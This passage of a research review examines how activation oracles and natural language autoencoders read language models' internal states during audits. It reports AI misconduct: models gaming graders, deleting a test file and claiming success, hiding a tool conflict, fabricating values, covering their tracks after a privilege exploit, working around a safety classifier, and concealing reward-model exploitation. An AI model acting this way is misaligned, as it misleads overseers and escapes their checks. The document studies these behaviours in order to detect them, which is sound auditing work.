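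A stricter test replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, which removed everything in the original activation that the description didn't convey. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where Lindsey and others had earlier located the rhyme planning. The failure on Opus 4.6 doesn't prove the description wrong, since the plan may be at another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may not be accurate enough to reproduce it.

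The successful edits show that the reconstructor interprets "mouse" in roughly its ordinary sense. If the pair had used "rabbit" and "mouse" as arbitrary code words, the edit probably would not have made the target write about mice. The edits also show that a change at this token can alter the rhyme. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the added mouse direction may simply promote the word "mouse". The edits might therefore have worked even if the target had not been planning "rabbit".

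Their other edit avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at the formula's last token and added the resulting vector there. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't add the word "odd", so it can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer.

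Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have reacted as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. As in their argument about evaluation awareness, the edited state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. A random vector is also a weak control, because it has no meaning. A vector from an unrelated negative edit, such as "praised" to "criticised", would test whether any unfavourable content is enough to produce the effect. The effect may also be fragile, since the model's preference for even numbers changed with the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

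To test whether steering can separate true claims from invented ones, researchers would have to edit claims they know to be false. For example, the description of the carrot couplet quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. If changing the jacket to a hat made the model write about hats as readily as the other edit made it write about mice, a successful edit would not be evidence that the original claim was true.

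## How training data and question wording change what the reader reports

Another way to identify a reader's own errors is to keep the activations fixed and change only the question or the reader. Because the activations hold the same information each time, any change in the answer comes from the reader. If one combination of reader and question gives the correct answer without guessing, the other combinations' failures can't be due to missing information.

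### Rewording the question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of questions shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. In one test, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question supplies a reason that the oracle would otherwise have to find, so an oracle that agrees with any plausible suggestion could do well on it without reading the target's activations. To check for this, researchers would need cases where the target had some other reason and the correct answer is "no".

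A question can also give the oracle material for an invented answer. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle's answer was that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, a reason unrelated to the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such inventions harder to interpret than an NLA's, because an oracle can build them around the question. For the same reason, they give more weight to an NLA's unprompted mention of a Russian-speaking user than to an oracle's "yes" when the question is whether the user is Russian. But a missing report is stronger evidence from an oracle than from an NLA, because the question at least directs the oracle to the right subject, while an NLA has room for only a few claims and may leave out something it could have reported.

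Rewording a yes-or-no question partly changes how readily the oracle answers "yes". Bauer and colleagues found that rephrasing a question changed accuracy much more than it changed AUC. A general lean towards "yes" or "no" doesn't affect AUC, so in such cases the oracle extracts about the same information under each wording, even though its final answers differ.

Researchers who know the right answers can pick the wording that works best. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping test, chose the better one on separate validation prompts, and reported its score. An auditor looking for an unknown secret can't choose the wording this way and should expect somewhat worse results.

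### Vague answers

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, about half of the answers that a judge checked were vague. In one case, the target was solving a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers and had become uncertain whether it had missed a constraint. When asked what the target was uncertain about, the oracle answered "whether the logical deductions are consistent with the given conditions." This may well be true, but it would be true of most logic puzzles. If the oracle would give the same answer when the target was uncertain about its arithmetic, an auditor can't use the answer to identify what the target was uncertain about.

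### Offering a list of answers

Multiple-choice questions rule out vague answers. On Jakkli and colleagues' questions about hesitations, the oracle was right 66% of the time when it chose among four reasons, but only about 10% of the time when it had to supply its own. However, guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, and the options can also make the correct answer easier to infer. The language model that saw little more than ". Wait" chose correctly in 7 of the 15 cases, and guessing would do at least that well only about 6% of the time.

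*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* makes the same comparison with 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. Each sample comes from a model that hides one of twenty words. In the open format, the oracle writes an answer. In the forced-choice format, the researchers take whichever of the twenty words the oracle gives the highest probability. The last two columns of the table cover the harder samples, where the oracle never named the hidden word in twenty answers to the open question.

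| Target model | Open answer correct | Forced choice correct | All twenty open answers missed | Forced choice correct in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 44% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 64% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 56% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 46% | 24% |

Guessing among the twenty candidates would be right 5% of the time, so narrowing the options can't explain the gain alone. In many samples where the open answer missed the hidden word, the activations held usable information, so the error was the oracle's. At least 98% of the wrong open answers named none of the candidates. The oracle wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from the question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* attributes this to generic words that would also make sensible replies and so take probability away from the hidden word.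 Forced choice removes those alternatives.

The method works only if the right answer is on the list, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective may have no list.

### Changing what the oracle trains on

Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on system-prompt questions alone, on those plus classification questions, and on the full mix, which adds context prediction. The full mix did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within error of the best in the other two. Adding a dataset also adds examples, so they ran another comparison on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples in each condition. Replacing 60% of the question-and-answer examples with context prediction improved most of the scores. Training on the full million examples improved them further.

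The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, can matter as much as the data. Oracles trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% on the hidden-gender test with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best, compared with 50% for guessing. Oracles trained on the full mix were much less sensitive to the learning rate. For Claude Haiku 3.5, changing the learning rate sometimes improved the oracle's yes-or-no answers but made its open answers worse, or the reverse. A single oracle's failure is therefore weak evidence about the target, because another training run on the same data might have succeeded.

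Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied what the oracle learned before it learned to answer questions. Some oracles started from the describing half of an NLA, taken at four points in its training. Others started from PastLens models, which learn to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before an activation. They then trained all of the oracles on Pan and colleagues' questions. Every NLA-based oracle beat one trained only on the questions. But learning to describe activations more completely through further NLA training didn't reliably make an oracle better at answering questions about them. An oracle that started from the initial training on Claude's summaries sometimes beat those that started from later stages.

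The PastLens oracles were often about as good as the NLA-based ones and took less compute to train. But after two or three million PastLens examples, their output on a test about hints in a model's reasoning was an attempt to reconstruct the preceding text, not an answer to the question. This failure is easy to recognise. An oracle that first reconstructs the text and then answers from it is doing much the same thing, but its output looks normal.

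### An improved recipe

Bauer and colleagues varied the training recipe in several ways to look for causes of vague and invented answers. They gave every oracle the same amount of training and measured the results for Qwen3-8B with AObench, on a scale where 0 is chance.

| Change | Effect on the AObench score |
|---|---|
| New question-and-answer data | 0.244 to 0.310 |
| Context prediction on the target's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.244 to 0.274 |
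| Activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 | +0.025 |
| Activations from layers 21 to 25 together | +0.05 |
| Adding the activations at twice the strength | small gain |
| Full recipe | 0.244 to 0.435 |

The new questions had the largest effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them by splitting a piece of the target's reasoning in two and asking about something in the second part. It tried to choose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations there. Sonnet saw only the text, though, so it couldn't check what the activations contained. If the target had not yet settled on its next step, the training rewarded the reader for guessing well what such a model usually does next.

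The new context-prediction text is "on-policy", meaning the target wrote it. Bauer and colleagues expected this to help because the target's activations should contain more information about its own next words than about the rest of someone else's web page. The gain was modest, and they caution that the new questions also came from the target's own reasoning, so the two changes overlap.

The extra layers change what the oracle receives, so an improvement from adding them could mean either that layer 18 lacked the information or that the original oracle failed to read it. The same applies to extra token positions. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of positions they supplied, and suggest that the relevant information is spread over many activations. Only improvements from the new training data and the stronger injection are evidence about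 the reader alone.

The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is again chance, mostly because of the new questions and extra layers. The effect on hallucination is less clear. Bauer and colleagues say hallucination first got worse, because an oracle that makes more specific claims has more chances to be wrong. They say the hallucination score, where higher is better, then improved steadily from 68.8% to 84.6%, so the 68.8% may be the score after the first change and not the original oracle's. Doubling the injection strength raised this score from 79% to 85% but hardly affected the overall result.

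AObench limits text inversion by including questions that the captured text doesn't answer. For example, the oracle has to name a Taboo model's hidden word, or predict which exam answer the target would choose if someone interrupted its reasoning and made it answer immediately. On other items, though, an oracle can succeed by reconstructing the text, which is enough to identify the subject of a problem, avoid obviously wrong claims about it, or report the numbers in an equation. These three tests make up most of the hallucination score, so a better score could partly reflect better text inversion. The improvement on identical tokens from different contexts is stronger evidence that the new oracle also reads more of the target's state.

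Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal but the gains in ease of use substantial. They also trained oracles on narrow tasks, where the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. This result is hard to interpret because both tools may have extracted everything the activations contain, or both may have needed more training examples.

### Answers that pass through a short list of concepts

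Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, changed the reader's structure so that people could inspect the information behind each answer. Their reader has two parts. For each token, an encoder scores the activation *a* against 32,768 learned directions, which they call concepts. It keeps the 16 highest scores, sets the rest to zero and turns the result back into a vector:

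*a′ = W_emb · TopK( W_enc · a + b )*

The second part, the decoder, is a language model that receives *a′* and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the 16 concepts it selects can't depend on what is asked. Huang and colleagues trained both parts together on web text to predict the next 16 tokens from the activations of the previous 16. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama 3.1 8B assumed about its user.

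This design can omit information in two ways. First, the encoder keeps only a limited number of concepts. Suppose an activation scores 6 for "chemistry", 5 for "instructions" and 1 for "test", and the encoder keeps only two. The decoder then receives the same input as if "test" had scored 0, so rewording the question cannot recover the difference. Second, the training objective leads the encoder to learn concepts that help predict the next few words, so a suspicion that affects the target's behaviour only much later may never get a concept of its own.

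Huang and colleagues observed the first kind of omission by removing the bottleneck from a trained reader and giving the decoder the full activations. They tested whether the reader recognised that a disguised prompt was about to make the target give dangerous instructions. With one kind of disguise, the reader recognised this more than three times as often without the bottleneck. The decoder had never trained on full activations, which should have made its task harder, so the gain is good evidence that the activations held information the encoder had discarded. Keeping 32 concepts instead of 16 also helped, but keeping 64 sometimes made the results worse, probably because the input then differed too much from the training data.

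With more training, the bottleneck hurt performance less on some tests. When the researchers added a concept to the target's activations, a reader with a 16-concept bottleneck eventually named it about as often as a reader without one. On questions about the user, removing the bottleneck helped after 18 million tokens of training but hurt after 36 or 72 million.

Training with a bottleneck also seems to produce a better decoder. Without its bottleneck, Huang and colleagues' reader has the same structure as one built with Pan and colleagues' method. When Huang and colleagues trained the second kind of reader on the same data and gave it the same activations, it recognised the disguised prompts much less often than their own. The wording of the question also affected recognition. Huang and colleagues tried three questions and reported the best result for each method and disguise, so all the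 recognition rates are somewhat optimistic.

The list of concepts helps locate an error. If a relevant concept is on the list and the answer leaves it out, the decoder failed. If the concept isn't on the list but a probe finds it in the activation, the encoder dropped it. If neither the encoder nor the probe finds it, the information may be missing, though both could have failed.

However, tracing an answer to a concept doesn't show that the answer is true. When Llama refused harmful requests, Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the model was "more concerned about the user or itself", and about half the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. But that description also includes full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many ordinary prompts. A useful check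 would be to measure how often it appears when Llama answers harmless requests.

A second example has better support. Llama sometimes claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned dates in about 30% of its answers about such errors. Concepts related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Meng and others had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, so there is evidence that the target uses this information.

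### Measuring the oracle's confidence

Readers could be more useful if they indicated when their answers were likely to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares several ways to measure confidence in the answers of the same four oracles. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Target model | Number the oracle writes | Probability of "very high" | Agreement among 20 answers | Forced choice |
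|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, the Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, so the answer was useless. For the second column, they asked the same question but compared the probabilities that the oracle gave to five labels from "very low" to "very high". The most likely label was nearly always "very high", but its exact probability distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well. Like the oracles that default to "No", this oracle held information that its written answer didn't show.

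Confidence scores are calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. A good AUC doesn't guarantee this. When confidence is measured by how often repeated answers agree, calibration depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. For the Gemma 2 oracle, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.04 at 1.75. The best temperature differed between oracles, but five hidden words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature.

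These results come from oracles trained on the original models' activations. Oracles trained on a model that hides a word can assign high confidence to an answer that misses the word, so a calibrated temperature or a confidence threshold should be checked again before it is used with them.

### Can a reader distinguish "not there" from "I cannot read it"?

Auditors can use a confidence score to discard answers below a threshold. Bauer and colleagues did this on the Taboo task, where the oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. They sampled ten answers for each case and kept only cases where at least 80% agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the answer was correct in 94.3% of them.

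Out of 1,000 cases, the oracle would therefore answer 194 and get about 183 right. It would abstain on the other 806, including roughly 280 where a single answer would have been correct. Every target in this task hides a word, so an abstention shows only that the oracle's answers disagreed, not that there was no secret.

Testing abstention on the twenty hidden-word models has the same limitation. Low confidence can show that an answer is likely to be wrong, but not that the secret is absent, because every model has one. Forced choice may also suggest a secret where there is none, because the probabilities of the twenty words have to add up to 100%. If an oracle gives "moon" a probability of one in a million and each of the other nineteen words one in a hundred million, forced choice reports "moon" with 84% confidence. Running forced choice on the original model, which hides no word, would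 show how often this happens.

Good calibration doesn't solve the problem either. If half the targets have a secret, a reader that ignores the activations and always reports a 50% chance of a secret is perfectly calibrated. But it can't distinguish targets that have a secret from targets that don't, and it reports 50% for both.

Logic also limits what a reader can report about its own failures. If it extracts the same thing from a vector that contains a secret and from one that doesn't, it will give the same answers for both, apart from random variation. Training can't teach it to answer "I cannot read it" for the first and "not there" for the second, because to separate them reliably it would have to detect the secret's presence.

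A reader can still report partial information. It might detect that a target is hiding a word without being able to identify the word. It could also learn to report that it usually fails on certain layers or subjects. That would warn an auditor not to treat a missing report as evidence that the information is absent. But the warning would be based on the reader's record on similar cases, so it wouldn't show whether this activation contains the information.

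Jakkli and colleagues suggest training oracles to admit uncertainty, which would require examples where the right response is to abstain. Such examples are hard to label because researchers often don't know what an activation contains. Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination and vagueness by rewarding preferred answers during training, but the results were unstable, and they struggled to get a language model to judge the answers correctly.

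The wording of the abstention option can also make answers ambiguous. Some of Jakkli and colleagues' questions asked whether the model was uncertain about something and added "If no, say not sure". An oracle that followed this instruction would say "not sure" when it read that the target was confident, and might say the same when it could read nothing. The oracle also answered "The assistant is not sure if it is missing any information", which could describe the target's uncertainty or its own. Separate answers for "the target is confident" and "I can't tell" would be clearer. Researchers could then compare how often the oracle chooses "I can't tell" on activations where a probe finds information the oracle misses, and on activations from matched targets that never had the information. If the rates are equal, the oracle's abstention doesn't indicate whether the information is there.

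## Evidence from audits of working models

An audit of a working model has no answer key, unlike a hidden-word test, where somebody chose the word. The auditor is often trying to find the cause of odd behaviour that nobody intended. If a reader suggests a cause, the auditor has to check it another way, such as by changing the prompt, searching the training data or using a tool with different weaknesses.

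Such a check may confirm only part of the reader's report. If the reader reports that a model deleted a file to please a grader, an auditor can use a log to confirm that the model deleted the file, but not why.

Anthropic has published cases from its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners. Both audits used NLAs. The system card for Opus 4.6, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, called the tool an activation oracle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview renames it an activation verbalizer, because the tool doesn't learn from questions with known answers.

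### Russian answers to English prompts

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the user's message contained the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before that word. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the switch didn't depend on the word "vodka".

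They then searched for language names in the NLA's descriptions of five transcripts in which the model switched languages, one each to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The name of the new language appeared well before the model wrote in it, and other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the NLA was not mentioning foreign languages at random. But all five transcripts contained a switch, so testing whether the mentions predict one would also require similar prompts that the model answered in English.

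The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's "real" native language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty fine-tuning data, in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found data that matched.

This is a good check because the search didn't depend on the NLA and could have found nothing. But the result supports the suspected cause of the behaviour more strongly than it supports the NLA's exact wording. The activations may have encoded only that the answer would be in Russian, and the NLA may have turned this into a claim about the user. Someone who only wants to fix the data can ignore the difference. Retraining without the faulty examples would test the cause directly.

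How much the NLA contributed is less clear. An engineer who saw Russian answers to English prompts might have suspected a translation error without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that they wouldn't have known what to ask a tool that needs a question, which is a fair argument for NLAs over oracles. To show an advantage over reading the transcripts, they would need a second team that had only the transcripts.

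In another case, Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as its answer although its own calculations gave 24. Before they used the NLA, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. They report that the NLA helped trace the behaviour to the model's training data.

### A calculation with a rigged tool

Anthropic discusses misreported tool results in the system card for Opus 4.6, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analyse one example. The model received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The system prompt said users couldn't see the tool's output but also told the model to report results accurately. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

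The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later used that number instead of the tool's result. An NLA reads one vector at a time, so it can indicate that 491 was present at a token but not where the final answer came from. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. The model drew on both numbers when it wrote the answer, but more strongly on the one it had calculated.

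The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion relies on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and we can't tell from this case how often this NLA would mention a plan to deceive if there were one. The attribution graph doesn't help, because it traces where the number came from, not why the model left out the conflict. As a positive control, researchers could instruct the model to hide a tool's result and see whether the descriptions of tokens before the answer mention the plan.

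Bazzani and Mossing built a test closer to such a control. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete without missing information, and kept the episodes where it reliably invented the missing value without saying so. A judge looked for signs in an NLA's descriptions that the value was made up. The judge found such signs only about 1% of the time on transcripts with nothing made up, so finding them is fairly good evidence of fabrication. But the detection rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare NLAs. When a single NLA's descriptions show no signs of fabrication, an auditor can't tell whether its training run produced a poor detector.

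### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of the script. It wrote nothing about being graded. The NLA's descriptions at that variable referred to a compliance marker for "potential checkers" and a trick to get past checks on the code.

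This case has less confirmation than the other two. Anthropic says it didn't test whether the reasoning about a grader affected what the model did. The variable suggests an attempt to mislead someone, since a false label that does nothing has no other obvious purpose. For the same reason, anyone who read the script could have guessed the explanation, and an NLA could have produced it after reconstructing only the variable's name. One test would be to run the NLA on the same line in a script supplied by the user. If the descriptions still mentioned a trick, they would be based on the text and not the model's intention.

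In a second case, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, and some mentioned worry about losing marks for the deletion. Anthropic found a sparse-autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules that was active during the deletion, but found none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic still trusts the NLA because so many descriptions mention grading, and it suspects that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader-awareness feature.

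That may be right, but the number of mentions is weaker evidence than it appears. One NLA wrote all the descriptions, and the text already brought up grading, because the system prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from making the tests pass. It would be useful to compare how often such mentions occur in runs with the same prompt where the model did not change the test file.

Blaming the sparse autoencoder for the missing feature is also reasonable, since it can only detect features it has learned. But then the autoencoder couldn't have tested the NLA's claim about a grader, because failing to find a matching feature wouldn't have counted against the claim, even though finding one would have supported it.

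According to Bazzani and Mossing, a later audit of Claude Opus 4.8 found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. The NLA can't have copied the idea from the text there, but it could have inferred it, because training tasks often look like exercises that someone will grade.

### A model that conceals why it behaves oddly

In one auditing benchmark, the investigation is open-ended but the answer is known. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and others trained to exploit errors in reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well, which can include kinds of answer that the reward model scores too highly.

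The target was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 such preferences, ranging from recipes with chocolate to answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. It was then trained to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this target. Depending on the run, the agent could talk to the target, search its training data, inspect features from a sparse autoencoder or read an NLA's descriptions. It had to list as many of the odd behaviours as it could and identify their root cause. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoder and the NLA on generic text that didn't mention the invented study.

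Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the target knew about the reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so a list of odd behaviours wasn't enough. The researchers adapted an earlier rubric that they thought gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, then applied it unchanged to every run. The added credit is reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence that an NLA produces. Grading only the root cause that each report names, whatever the evidence, would show how much of the NLA's advantage depends on the added credit.

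| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rise from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Wins rise | No reliable gain |
| Only the pretraining data | No gain | No reliable gain |

The figures in the first row come from Anthropic's summary for general readers. In a typical successful case, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

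Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search everything. The documents about the Oxford study are in the pretraining data, where a search for "reward model" finds them almost immediately, but agents that also had the fine-tuning data mostly searched that data instead. The NLA is therefore most useful when an auditor doesn't have the incriminating documents or doesn't know where to look for them.

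Even so, the NLA-equipped agents without training data failed in at least 85% of runs on a target that was known to have a hidden motive. If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a model has a hidden motive, and the agent never raises a false alarm, one failed audit lowers that probability only to about 46%, even at the higher success rate of 15%.

If repeated audits were independent, ten runs would find the motive at least once in 72% to 80% of cases. But the ten reports might give several different root causes, and the auditor would still need to work out which one was right. Running the same agents on an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often they report a motive that isn't there.

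### The same model at two layers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the benchmark's NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, because Lindsey and others had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up didn't mention reward models, but they often mentioned particular biases, so they were reading something relevant about the target.

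An auditor with only the later-layer NLA would have learned about the chocolate but not the motive, even though information about the motive was present several layers earlier. The researchers could choose the better layer because of earlier work on this target, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have. They also used a depth of two-thirds of the way up the model when they evaluated NLAs for three Claude models, including Opus 4.6.

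The later-layer NLAs may not have made an error, since Lindsey and others also found no feature for reward-model bias at later layers. The target may use the concept in its early layers to decide what to write, and later represent only the decision, such as adding chocolate. Or the later layers may hold the concept in a form that both tools miss. A probe trained to detect the concept at each layer could help distinguish these explanations.

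Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and applied it to several layers of Taboo models. For six of the twenty hidden words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), it revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24. Differences between training runs can't explain this, because they used the same NLA for every layer. The earlier layers should have been harder to read because the NLA hadn't trained on them, so the words were probably much clearer there.

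They also trained an NLA that reads layers 8 to 35 together, and it did better on the same six words. With this NLA, an auditor doesn't have to guess which layer to read. But the reward still depends on reconstructing layer 24 alone, so it gives the NLA little incentive to report information from other layers that doesn't help reconstruct layer 24. The six words are also the ones for which they report the layer effect, so the improvement could be smaller for an arbitrary secret.

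### Why this reader could expose what its target concealed

The benchmark's NLA started from the weights of the concealing model, but its descriptions generally mentioned reward-model sycophancy more often as its training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this on nine prompts, some as general as "What is your hidden goal?", and the descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. Bersia and Gaintseva's hidden-word study gives a reason to expect trouble from such a start, because their oracles got worse at naming a word after training on activations from a model that hides it.

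These results don't directly contradict each other. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles could still name the word, but much less often than an oracle trained on the original model's activations. The benchmark compares agents with and without an NLA, not NLAs trained on different models, so an NLA trained on an ordinary Haiku 3.5 might expose the motive more or less often than this one.

| | Hidden-word oracles | Benchmark NLA |
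|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Answer questions and predict nearby text | Describe an activation well enough to rebuild it |
| Starting weights | The original Qwen3-8B, according to the paper's appendix | The concealing model |
| Training activations | From a model that hides a word | From the concealing model |
| Target | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Secret | One word | A motive behind dozens of behaviours |
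| Success | The exact word appears in the answer | An agent's report identifies the motive |

The training objective and the kind of secret could together explain the different results. The hidden-word oracles may have learned to ignore a constant trace of the secret because relying on it led to wrong answers in training. Reconstruction doesn't penalize the NLA for using such a trace, but it doesn't reward mentioning one either, because the reconstructor can learn to add the same vector to every reconstruction regardless of the description. It rewards descriptions of what differs between activations. The reward-model concept seems to vary within a conversation, since the descriptions mention it most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

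If this is right, an NLA trained on the leaf model might also leave out the word when the target isn't giving hints. This would be because the word doesn't help reconstruction, not because the NLA had learned to suppress it.

The NLA's success could also be explained by its starting weights, which come from a model trained on documents about the Oxford study. The NLA could therefore recognise chocolate in a recipe and supply the connection to reward models from memory, much as Li and colleagues' reader supplied favourite foods that its target had never learned. This would still be useful to an auditor, because in this case the target has the same knowledge in its weights, but it wouldn't show that the target represented the motive at that token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves suggest that NLA training elicits the concealing model's latent knowledge.

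The difference between layers is evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. The NLAs at the later layer mentioned particular biases but did not connect them to reward models. If they started from the same weights, they could have made the connection from memory too.

The benchmark also gives weak evidence about whether readers inherit a tendency to conceal from the models they start from. An NLA that started from the concealing model still named the motive, which would have been harder if it had inherited that tendency. This result fits better with the idea that the hidden-word oracles learned to ignore a signal. However, the NLA's initial training on summaries, or its later reinforcement learning, could have removed an inherited tendency.

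This comparison did not test the effects of scale or of the target's training data. The data could matter, because the hidden-word oracles' blind spot shrank when the targets also trained on ordinary chat. A secret spread over dozens of behaviours might also leave a weaker constant trace than a single word does.

Other NLA studies of Taboo models, including Bazzani and Mossing's, don't resolve the question, because their readers come from the original models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that training a new reader for each fine-tuned copy would take more resources than the audit. A direct comparison would require training an oracle and an NLA on activations from the same Taboo model. Each would be trained twice, once starting from the original weights and once from the hiding model's weights. Researchers outside Anthropic could do this, since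 Qwen3-8B is open.

### How system cards use readers

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used the NLA mainly to examine selected transcripts and look for unspoken evaluation awareness. It monitored training on a larger scale with sparse-autoencoder features. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run the NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose where to look, and a concept may go unreported because nobody ran the NLA on the right token.

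Anthropic warns in the system card that the NLA can make up details, but it treats consistent mentions of a concept, especially at several tokens, as "solid evidence" that the activations represent the concept. The tests of recurrence don't justify that much confidence, because false claims recur too. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says it tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

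The NLA in the system card came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and the analyses covered several early versions of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs seem to work well on related versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. Starting from an earlier version might even help, because if a model learns to conceal something late in training, a reader trained on an earlier version has had no chance to learn to ignore it.

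The system card's other cases show how hard it can be to check one tool against another. In one, Mythos Preview found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the exploit to disable itself afterwards. It wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The NLA described a "cleanup to avoid detection", and sparse-autoencoder features for strategic manipulation were active. Both tools' outputs conflicted with the model's stated reason. But the model had also called its approach "sneaky", so an auditor with only the transcript would have been suspicious too.

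In another case, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permissions flag to a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Sparse-autoencoder features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, while the NLA described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic argues that these results are compatible because the features may show that the model was getting around a check without showing that it considered this wrong. That may be right, but if results this different count as compatible, comparing the tools is a weak test of either.

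Anthropic used two tools to detect evaluation awareness, the NLA and a probe that it describes as somewhat noisy, and their results agreed only weakly. It illustrated the finding with four transcripts that both tools had flagged. The agreement makes those four examples more credible, but it doesn't establish how often the NLA is right about the other transcripts.

The system card treats a missing report more carefully in a case where Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for credentials. Both tools indicated that the model represented the search as risky, but neither gave clear evidence that it represented the search as wrong. Anthropic does not conclude from this that the model lacked that representation.

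Caveats can disappear when others repeat these findings. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that the model "reasoned internally about how to obfuscate its actions to avoid grader detection". The system card presents this as an interpretation of an NLA's descriptions, and Anthropic didn't test whether any such reasoning affected the model's behaviour.

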